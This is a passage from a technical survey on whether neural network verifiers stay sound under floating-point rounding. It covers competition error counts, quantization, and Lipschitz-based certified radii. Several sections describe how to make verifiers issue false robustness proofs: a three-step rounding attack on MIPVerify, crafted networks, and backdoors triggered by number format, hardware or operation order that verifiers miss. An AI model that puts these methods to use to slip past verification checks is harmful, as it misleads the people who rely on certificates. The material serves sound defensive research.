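In the mixed-integer encoding, rounding errors can occur before the solver starts. If rounding makes the limit u slightly too small, the constraint y ≤ u × a excludes outputs that the network can produce, and a counterexample may be among them. The solver also rounds, since it works in double precision. If it computes a branch's minimum as slightly above zero when the true value is slightly below, it discards a branch that contains a counterexample.

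Solvers also have deliberate tolerances. By default, Gurobi, a commercial solver that many verifiers use, accepts a switch value within 10^-5 of a whole number. If u is 100, a switch set to 0.00001 counts as off but allows y to be as large as 0.001, when it should be 0. This tolerance enlarges the set of solutions, so on its own it produces false counterexamples, not false proofs.

SMT solvers can in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but according to Jia and Rinard, those applied to neural networks all use inexact floating-point arithmetic for speed. Bound propagation is also vulnerable to rounding errors. Each bound is a long sum of products, and a verifier that rounds to the nearest floating-point number can return a lower bound that is slightly too high.

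### Attacking a complete verifier

Users had already noticed occasional wrong answers from complete verifiers, but Jia and Rinard were the first to produce them systematically. They targeted MIPVerify, which uses the mixed-integer encoding and Gurobi. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the digits at a radius of 0.1 and 44.73% of the photographs at a radius of 2/255.

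The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until the verifier accepts it at one brightness but rejects it at another, less than 10^-7 darker.
2. Raise the margin that the verifier must prove until it returns a violating input. This input has almost the smallest margin in the region.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of that input, and keep the changes that lower the margin in the running network.

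When Jia and Rinard shifted a single pixel by up to 10^-6, the network's scores changed erratically, although no ReLU switched on or off. Shifts this small barely affect the output in exact arithmetic, but they alter how intermediate results round.

They ran the attack on 32 images from each dataset against five of PyTorch's implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. The table shows how many of the 32 images yielded a false certificate.

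| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them.

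The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the input from step 2 had a margin below 8.3 × 10^-7 in the running network. In 18 of those the margin was already negative, so step 3 was unnecessary. The largest starting margin the attack overcame was 0.00032. Many of the attack's failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time in step 2, which left the starting point too far from the boundary. Rounding could therefore overturn only very small margins, and every success involved an image that the attackers had darkened to shrink its margin. The experiment shows that crafted inputs can defeat the verifier but does not measure how often it fails on ordinary images.

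Verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999 would give ordinary networks some margin for rounding error. Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has proved how large the error can be.

### Crafted networks

CROWN was much harder to fool with crafted inputs. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify certified all 64. The looseness of CROWN's bounds absorbs rounding errors, as the conservatism of a Lipschitz check does.

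This protection disappears when the adversary supplies the network. Jia and Rinard exploited a shortcut that verifiers use to save time. If a layer's ReLUs are always on, the layer is linear, and the verifier multiplies its weights into those of the next layer. The merged layer is the same in exact arithmetic, but its rounding errors differ. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which every ReLU is always on except the last, whose bias they set to the largest value that still keeps it off for every allowed input. The network compares this neuron's output with the constant 10^-7. In exact arithmetic the output is always 0, so the constant is always larger, and CROWN certified this. In the running network, rounding errors could push the output above 10^-7, and random search found inputs that did so for all five implementations.

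Scores around 10^-7 would look suspicious, but an attacker can multiply them by ten million and clip the result to a normal range. The attacker can also hide the large constant by spreading the multiplication over several layers, each with a factor of 10.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) crafted weights that made MIPVerify give wrong results. The weights differed so much in size that rounding removed a small but important term, much as it removes the 1 from 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. They could also attach this construction to an ordinary network as a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the network's answer, and the verifier failed to detect it. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected other numerical attacks to still work.

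### Hidden counterexamples

These attacks all depend on rounding, but SoundnessBench, the collection of test networks with planted counterexamples, detects false proofs whatever their cause. It was difficult to build because verifiers usually run a quick adversarial attack before they attempt a proof. If that attack finds the planted input, the proof procedure never runs and so is not tested.

To hide the counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region around an input and assigned it a wrong class. They then trained the network to assign that wrong class at the planted point and the right class at every point that an attack found. Two techniques let the network meet these conflicting goals. The training rewarded the wrong class only until it led by 0.01, since larger leads made the planted point easier to find. It also reused the attack points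 from the previous 300 passes through the data, because a network trained only on new ones tended to fail again on old ones. Finally, they discarded any planted point whose region did not withstand much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples.

In their main configurations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs of robustness for all ten hidden counterexamples in two of the networks with average pooling. The cause was the programming bug in their shared library, not rounding. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, gave false proofs for 29 of 30 hidden counterexamples in three other networks, two of which were small vision transformers. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi's routine for quadratic problems, but nobody has found the exact cause. PyRAT, the fourth verifier in the test, gave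 no false proofs but could not run the transformers.

Ordinary rounding probably does not explain Marabou's failures. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points lay from the nearest correctly classified input in two networks, one of them a transformer. These distances averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, thousands of times the unit roundoff of single precision. A solver tolerance could still explain the failures, since a network can magnify a tolerance far more than a single rounding.

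### Wrong answers in competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the best evidence of how verifiers behave when nobody is attacking them. The organisers run every tool on the same problems, and tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

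*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated the property being checked on the machine where a tool found them, but not on the machine where the organisers replayed them. The input was identical, but different hardware rounded the network's calculations differently. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10^-6. For network outputs between 8 and 16, that is about the distance between neighbouring single-precision numbers.

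The table shows each tool's wrong answers on the main set of benchmarks, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample. A dash means the tool did not compete.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10^-6 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
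| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The tolerance increased the number of wrong answers because each newly accepted counterexample refuted other tools' proofs. For example, 19 of NNV's 747 proofs became wrong answers. SobolBox is a special case because it searches for violations and declares a property true if the search suggests there are none, a method its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Among the other six tools, 51 of 6,432 proofs (0.8%) changed from right to wrong. A small share of the proofs therefore had almost no margin, even on problems that nobody had designed to exploit rounding.

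Some of those 51 proofs may have been correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that a property can be true as stated but false once a tolerance loosens its constraints. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes other tools' proofs. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10^-4, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the other tools' proofs stand. The organisers acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so borderline verdicts are repeatable but still depend on the software.

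The 2026 counts of wrong answers include several kinds of failure. Agate's 955 came largely from a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on one benchmark of small sentence classifiers. The new exact check on inputs may have rejected their counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues do not distinguish rejected counterexamples from false proofs, or rounding errors from bugs. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, gave one wrong answer, on a version of SoundnessBench that its own team had submitted. Without Agate, the tools gave 180 wrong answers and about 24,100 correct ones, an error rate of 0.7%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a wrong answer. Its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

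The true rate of false proofs could be higher, because the competition detects one only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on the same benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Again no tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but the scoring could not have shown it if they were wrong. The organisers eventually plan to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

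### Verifying the code itself

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs, including every rounding step. General software verifiers already do this for other C programs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well these verifiers handle neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The stated property is true in 450 of the programs and false in the other 462.

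Rounding can break even simple properties. Mathematically, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but a single-precision program returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. Manino and colleagues checked 115 such textbook properties of mathematical and activation functions on every possible single-precision input and found that rounding broke 29 of them.

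They then ran eight leading software verifiers with up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% of the programs, answered wrongly for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. About one definite answer in five was therefore wrong, a far worse record than that of the specialised verifiers at VNN-COMP, although the problems were different. The tools were unreliable even though they modelled the arithmetic exactly. Some programs call standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, that the tools do not fully support, but supplying the source code for these functions made little difference.

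The software verifiers also scale much less well. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, while in the 2026 competition α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It did so by reasoning about real numbers, using rounded arithmetic for its own calculations.

The benchmark also gives a rare measure of how often rounding matters in ordinary use. Manino and colleagues translated some older VNN-COMP problems into C and replayed the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of 208 false properties. This test covers only false properties, so it does not show how many proofs would still hold after the same translation.

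### Cheaper ways to allow for rounding

Outward rounding takes much less computation than modelling each operation exactly. PyRAT applies it to *zonotopes*, the shapes that affine arithmetic describes, and its developers claim floating-point soundness for runs on ordinary processors. In 2025 PyRAT ran on an ordinary processor and solved 2,092 problems, 81% as many as α,β-CROWN, which used a graphics card. Only part of that gap can be due to rounding, since the tools also differ in their algorithms and hardware. In 2026 PyRAT's team switched to a machine with a graphics card, where their soundness claim doesn't apply.

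Jia and Rinard consider two changes to the solver in complete verifiers. The solver could calculate with exact fractions, but this would probably be too slow, and the limits l and u would also have to be exact. Outward rounding is more practical, but its bounds must also allow for rounding in the running network, and a faster convolution method or a shorter number format can invalidate them.

Their third proposal changes the network so that rounding errors cannot accumulate. Suppose every activation and every weight is a multiple of 0.01. Then every exact sum of products is a multiple of 0.0001. If the hardware's error is always below 0.00005, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact value, whatever the order of operations. The verifier and the running network then compute identical values. Sound and complete verifiers already exist for networks restricted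 in this way, notably *binarized* networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. However, developers must design and train the network for this from the start, and researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

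## The verified network and the network that runs

A verifier can make no rounding errors of its own and still certify a network that violates the guarantee when run. Szász and colleagues precisely distinguished theoretical from practical soundness by stating separate verification problems for the real-valued network and the network as it runs in practice.

### Two verification problems

Let f(x) be a network's margin on input x in exact arithmetic. The *theoretical problem* is to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every real-valued x within distance ε of a chosen input.

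The *deployed problem* also needs a description of the environment, E, which covers the number format, rounding mode, hardware, software libraries and order of operations. Let r(x, E) be the set of margins that the running network could produce for x in that environment. There can be more than one because the order of additions varies from run to run on some machines. The problem is to prove that z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E) and every x within ε that the machine can represent.

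A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it never gives a false proof for the theoretical problem, and *practically sound* if it never gives one for the deployed problem. The two problems can have different answers. Rounding can make a positive margin negative or turn a tiny negative margin into zero, which counts as safe.

### Intervals that miss the output

A sum of three constants is enough to separate the two kinds of soundness. Just above 2^53, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares what a machine returns with what interval arithmetic returns for different orders of addition:

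| Order | Machine's result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |

A verifier that adds the small numbers first computes every step exactly, so its interval contains only the correct real-valued sum, 2^53 + 2. A machine that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2^53, which is outside that interval.

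Szász and colleagues prove that an interval computed by adding numbers in any order contains their exact sum. The interval also contains the result from a machine that uses the same order and number format, because the machine's rounding at each step lies between rounding down and rounding up. But if the machine may use any order, then for every rounding mode there are some numbers and a verifier order for which the interval does not contain a possible output.

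A verifier could solve this by finding the order that gives the lowest result, because the lower limit for that order holds for all the others. No simple rule finds that order. For 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest number first gives 2^53 + 6, while adding it last gives 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest order is NP-hard in general. More refined bounds don't solve the problem either. For a sum of constants, the straight-line bounds of CROWN reduce to ordinary intervals. Zonotopes with extra terms for rounding error are wider, but they can also miss an output, for instance with 2^53 and nine 1s.

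These results rule out interval evaluation in a single arbitrary order, but not practical soundness in general. A verifier only needs a number that is certainly no higher than the lowest possible output. The a priori bound for dot products holds for every order of addition. For the three-number sum, it allows an error of slightly more than 2, which is enough to cover 2^53. Murray's floating-point check uses bounds of this type. They are wider than intervals for a known order, and they apply only if the program actually adds up the products. Winograd convolution transforms the numbers first, so it needs its own bound.

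### Backdoors triggered by the environment

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits, trained to be robust at a radius of 0.1, and added a few neurons whose output depends on the computing environment, not the image. They work like the earlier sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose result depends on the number format. In the environment that triggers them, these neurons shift every label by one class, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

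Two of the crafted networks are sensitive to the number format, with one misbehaving in single precision and the other in double. Three more, called Order 1, Order 2 and Order 3, are sensitive to the order of additions, and Szász and colleagues designed them to be increasingly hard for verifiers. They ran these three in eight environments, covering every combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), hardware (processor or graphics card) and batch size (one or ten images). Order 1 misbehaved in five environments. With PyTorch on the graphics card, it misbehaved on single images but worked normally on batches of ten. Order 2 misbehaved in one environment and Order 3 in none.

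They then ran eight verifiers on 100 test images, 97 of which the complete verifiers had certified for the original network. In the table, "detected" means the verifier certified none of the images, and "missed" means it certified about as many as before. To test the number format, they gave each verifier the network that misbehaves in the format the verifier does not use.

| Verifiers | Number format | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
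|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

All the verifiers detected Order 1 because bounds computed from left to right already include the bad output. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order 2 to luck, for example because a verifier happened to use wider intervals or a different order of operations. DeepPoly and DeepZ widen their bounds to allow for floating-point error, while the library behind β-CROWN does not account for rounding, yet both kinds missed the hardest network.

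The number-format result is the most serious. Single precision is the usual format for networks, and every verifier that worked in double precision approved a network that fails almost completely in single precision. Order 3 is weaker evidence, since no tested environment triggered it. It counts as a failure only if a verifier has to cover every possible order. The backdoors also need very large weights. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that these are easy to notice but suggest ways to disguise them.

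Other attacks don't need such weights. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered pretrained image classifiers so that one chosen image lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then made small changes until two graphics cards assigned it to different classes. In single precision, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of the five Nvidia platforms they tried, except one pair that produced identical outputs on one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, but the attack became ineffective when it targeted more than four images at once. A certifier that required even a small margin would also refuse to certify such an image, because its margin is close to zero on both cards.

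An attacker can also craft the input without changing the model. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) amplified the differences between mathematical libraries, such as those from Intel, Nvidia and Apple, until the predicted label depended on which library was used.

### How much outputs differ in ordinary use

Small differences between machines are normal. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example in which two Intel processors labelled an image "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave it the same label with confidence 0.98742346. The label changed only after the researchers searched for an image on the boundary between two labels. The Intel processors labelled that image "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011, and the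 AMD processor labelled it "coat".

Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image classifiers on 75 combinations of hardware and found up to 26 different outputs for the same model and input. CPUs gave repeatable results, but the results depended on how many numbers the chip handles in one instruction and how many cores shared the work. Graphics cards were less predictable because the software times each available convolution algorithm once before the first image and chooses the fastest, so a momentary delay can change the choice. On one Nvidia P100, 33 runs used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. The differences in output rarely changed the labels given to natural images.

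*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) provides the most direct count of changed labels. Rane converted four image classifiers and a sentiment classifier with four standard tools and compared every decision with the original PyTorch model's, using 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict single precision changed any labels, which puts the rate of changes for each image model below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. Shorter formats changed some labels. TF32, which one of the tools, TensorRT, allows by default, keeps fewer digits in matrix multiplications and changed up to 0.11% of labels. Half precision changed up to 0.33%.

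Classifiers may be an easy case, since they make one decision per input. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, produces several candidates and ranks them. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) recorded 54 cases in which the top-ranked candidate changed between two generations of Google's TPU chips, and 62 between the newer TPU and an Nvidia card. The margin was at or above the median in 14 of the 54 cases and 23 of the 62, so a large margin did not reliably prevent a change. In language models, a tiny error can change one word, which can then change the rest of the text. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that answers changed even at high precision, and links these changes to questions at the limit of a model's ability.

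Larger differences appear in stress tests. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, assembled 100,000 artificial models from pieces of real ones and ran them with random inputs on five accelerators. They counted two outputs as equal if the difference was at most 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. AMD's chip matched Nvidia's for 99.8% of models, Intel's for 99.6%, Huawei's for 95% and Apple's for 86%. Some of the disagreements came from faulty implementations of individual operations, so these figures reflect bugs as well as rounding.

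Compilers can also change a program's result by reordering its arithmetic. In *BMOA*, Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026) chose difficult inputs for a sum whose true value is 1,952. The computed result was 61 under strict settings and 992 when the compiler was free to reorder the sum. The reordered result was more accurate, but a proof about the strict program would not cover it.

### Quantized networks

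*Quantization* replaces a network's weights, and usually its intermediate values, with small integers and a scale factor, so that the network runs faster and uses less memory. This is the same kind of substitution as before, but much larger. With 8 bits, a range from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.008, which is more than 100,000 times the unit roundoff of single precision.

Rane found that 8-bit conversion can change many individual decisions while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Four of the main 8-bit recipes for image models kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of labels. One conversion of the classifier ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by 0.15 points. On two networks designed for phones, every recipe reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 84 points.

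The result also depends on the sample of images that the tool uses to choose the scale factors. Two versions of ResNet-50, built with the same recipe from different samples of 256 images, disagreed on 3.4% of labels. Anyone who proves a property of "the 8-bit version" therefore has to specify the build.

At least where accuracy held up, most of the changed labels were on inputs where the winning class had only a small lead. In one conversion of DeiT, a small vision transformer, 84% of the changes fell in the tenth of images with the smallest lead. An image with a large certified radius usually has a large lead, so it will probably keep its label after quantization. Its certificate may still fail, because it also covers every neighbour within the radius, and the worst of these may have almost no lead. Rane compared labels only on unaltered images and sentences, so the results don't show how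 many certificates still hold.

Rane proposes a quick test for developers. Before any conversion, Rane selected the 200 training images on which the original model's top label had the smallest lead. Comparing the original and converted models' labels on these images flagged all 40 of the image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of labels, and none of the conversions that changed no labels. The test can detect that a conversion has altered decisions, but it can't establish that a verified property still holds.

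The number-format backdoor shows that, in crafted models, even a change from double to single precision can destroy a verified property. Quantization changes values much more, so an attacker who knows the victim's quantization recipe should have more room to exploit the difference. The safest course is to verify the quantized network itself, but this is computationally harder. The usual verification problems are NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks, while verifying quantized ones is PSPACE-hard, which most theorists believe is harder.

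### Proofs that cover the running program

**Fixing the order of operations.** If an environment always adds in the same order, and the verifier follows that order with the same format and rounding rules, interval bounds are practically sound. Szász and colleagues consider this the most realistic approach, although they did not build such a verifier. TensorFlow, another widely used library, has a setting that always takes the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. This is slower, and Schlögl and colleagues point out that different graphics cards support different algorithms, so their results can still differ. A proof that relies on a fixed order covers only one configuration, and a new driver or even a different batch size can invalidate it.

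**Integer inference.** Sums of integers are exact in any order, as long as they fit in the available digits. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that two models each produced byte-identical final outputs on two different ARM processors for 500 images. On a subset of 50 images, every intermediate value matched as well. But quantization changed the networks, and the 8-bit versions disagreed with the full-precision ones on 40 of the 500 labels for one model and 34 for the other.

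The approach can fail at the step that scales each sum back down to 8 bits, because software can round differently there. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit model with fixed scale factors on several kinds of hardware. Two boards that shared the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000 test images, but four pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. In single precision every pair agreed on all 1,000, so in this test the integer version was less portable than the floating-point one. One Qualcomm chip ignored the supplied scale factors, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without an error message. Integer inference therefore makes the network that runs match the verified one only if the specification also fixes the rescaling and the hardware follows that specification.

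**Verifying the deployed code** covers every rounding step that the source code specifies, but the results on NeuroCodeBench 2.0 showed that the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues also cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication methods equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Libraries of formally verified, correctly rounded mathematical functions remove one difference between installations, but the compiler must still preserve the order of operations in the source code.

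**Adding disturbances to the proof.** *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) builds the error into the safety property for neural networks that control machines. It starts from an existing method for proving that a controller is safe for unlimited time. The method first proves that a certain set of actions keeps a physical system safe, then uses a network verifier to show that the network always chooses from this set. Both steps assume real arithmetic.

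The paper's introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall, and the rule is that v must be at least 0 and T × v at most p. In exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall. But when p is 0 the only permitted speed is 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because repeated errors can still push the robot forward until it touches the wall. The rule leaves no margin for error, so no number format is precise enough. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose v so that T × (v + δ) is at most p, which keeps it safe for any error up to δ.

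Teuber and colleagues treat this as a game. One player chooses the control actions, and an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within the limit δ. They first check that the rule leaves the controller a safe choice in every situation. Next, they use verifiers for real arithmetic to check that all the network's choices are safe under the disturbance. Finally, a tool called Daisy generates a fixed-point program, which stores numbers as integers with a set number of binary places, and bounds the program's error to ensure that it stays below δ. The disturbance can also represent errors in sensors and motors.

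The tolerance can make the program faster. For a simple robot controller, the safety proof held for errors up to 0.25. A 32-bit program had an error of about 0.000005 and took 68 machine cycles. A version with at most 17 bits took 30 cycles and was still provably safe.

They applied the method to larger controllers for adaptive cruise control and for aircraft collision avoidance:

| Controller | Proof in real arithmetic | Proof with disturbances | Generating the program |
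|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

The analysis exposed a flaw in the published rule for cruise control with continuous acceleration. The rule relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so any braking error could make it unsafe. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule before verifying the network.

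The three-action controller chooses between braking, holding and accelerating, and rounding errors will unavoidably change some of its decisions near a boundary. The proof still holds if every action the controller might choose there under these errors is safe. A robustness certificate doesn't allow such changes, because it requires the same label throughout the region.

These networks are small. Each cruise control network has 256 ReLUs and just over 12,000 parameters, and each collision avoidance network has 270 ReLUs. The method also needs a physical model with a proven set of safe actions, which doesn't exist for most uses of neural networks. Where such a model exists, the guarantee covers the fixed-point program as well as the ideal network, provided that Daisy and the hardware compiler work correctly.

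## Certified radii from margins and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz certificate requires only a margin and a bound on how fast that margin can fall as the input changes, without a physical model or a search. The calculation is short enough to trace every rounding error, which is easiest for a linear classifier.

### The exact radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies the input x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and picks one of two classes by the sign of w · x + b. The boundary is the flat surface on which this score is zero, and the distance from x to the boundary is

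R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and the length is 5, so R = 4. Moving x straight towards the boundary by 4 gives (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly 0.

Because R is exact, this certificate has no slack to absorb errors, and a computed radius slightly larger than R includes inputs on the other side of the boundary. Jin and colleagues designed a search for such inputs. It moves x towards the boundary by the computed radius, randomly shifts each coordinate by up to two floating-point numbers in either direction, and checks whether any result is classified differently from x. Standard attacks move in coarser steps and miss these inputs. Trying every candidate is impossible, since there are about 131,000 double-precision numbers between 10 and 10 + 2^-32 alone.

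Computing the distance between the new input and the original also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the distance, computed in ordinary floating point, is no larger than the certified radius. In the strong model, the attacker computes an upper limit on the distance with interval arithmetic, and the attack succeeds if this limit is within the radius. Only a success in the strong model proves that the input lies inside the radius.

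The table gives the attack's success rates. A dash means that Jin and colleagues did not try the strong model.

| Classifier | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 features | up to about 50% | up to about 5% |
| Support vector machines, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with 1 hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | – |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | – |
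| The same, with only positive hidden-layer weights | 60.76% | – |

For random linear classifiers, the rate in the weak model levels off near 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time and too small the other half. The attack exploited errors of around 10^-15.

The support vector machines are linear classifiers trained to keep both classes far from the boundary, and each one separated two of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST. For one image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the computed length of the adversarial change was 333.6087764918924. The attack worked on at least one image for 44 of the 45 machines in the weak model, but for only 11 in the strong model. So many of the weak model's successes probably depended on rounding in the measured distance, although the strong model's cautious limit may have excluded some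 genuine successes.

Network verifiers take a radius as input and report whether it is safe. Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example for each image, moving in steps of 10^-5, and then ran the verifier with the exact distance to that example as the radius. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, and the mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 for the ordinary network. Jin and colleagues chose each radius to reach just past the boundary, so these rates don't measure how often a verifier fails at a radius chosen in advance.

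### Why a fixed allowance fails

Jin and colleagues show that no single constant, subtracted from every computed radius, is enough to cover the rounding error, because the error depends on the number of features and the size of the values. They built a classifier whose weights are all 3.3 × 10^-9, with a constant b of 3.3 × 10^9, and gave it an input whose values are all 3.3 × 10^9. As they added features, the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000. This is tiny relative to the radius, which is above 10^16, but far too large for an allowance of 0.1 to cover. Subtracting a fixed percentage can also fail, because w · x and b almost cancel near the boundary and the relative error can be very large.

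They fix this by evaluating the formula in interval arithmetic and returning the lower limit as the radius. They prove that this radius is sound if the formula is sound in exact arithmetic and every operation rounds outward. With this change, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell to 0% in both threat models. Rounding in the classifier that assigns the label still needs a separate bound.

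### From one layer to a deep network

No simple formula gives the distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary. Computing the network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so certifiers compute an upper bound on it one layer at a time.

If u and v are two inputs to a layer with matrix M, the layer's outputs before the ReLU differ by M(u − v), because any constants the layer adds cancel. The length of this difference is at most ‖M‖ × ‖u − v‖, where ‖M‖ is the operator norm (also called the spectral norm). A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the same limit holds after it. Repeating the argument for every hidden layer shows that if two inputs to the network are ε apart, the distance between their outputs at the last hidden layer is at most ε times the product of the layers' norms.

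The last layer computes each class's score as a dot product with one row of its matrix. The margin of class A over class B is therefore a dot product with the difference between their two rows, and it changes by at most the length of that difference times the distance between the layer's inputs. Combining these limits gives

L = ‖row A − row B‖ × ‖M₁‖ × ‖M₂‖ × … for all the hidden layers.

If two hidden layers have norms 2 and 1.5 and the row difference has length 0.5, then L = 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. A margin of 0.6 certifies every radius below 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

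The product is usually too large because the difference between two inputs rarely points in the direction of greatest stretch at every layer. For an ordinary network, the resulting radii are too small to be useful, so developers train networks specifically to have a small L. Leino and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). They add an output class whose score is the highest value, among the rival classes, of the score plus L × ε. This class wins when the certification check fails, so ordinary training for accuracy also teaches the network to pass the check.

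Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, illustrate the benefit with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph. Their tutorial also explains that the method is limited by the attention layers in language models, which have no Lipschitz constant. These layers multiply functions of the input by each other, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have proposed modified attention layers that have one, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

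### Approaching the norm from below and from above

The bound is reliable only if the norms in it are. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. If the margin is 1 and every other factor in L is 1, the correct radius is 1/2.

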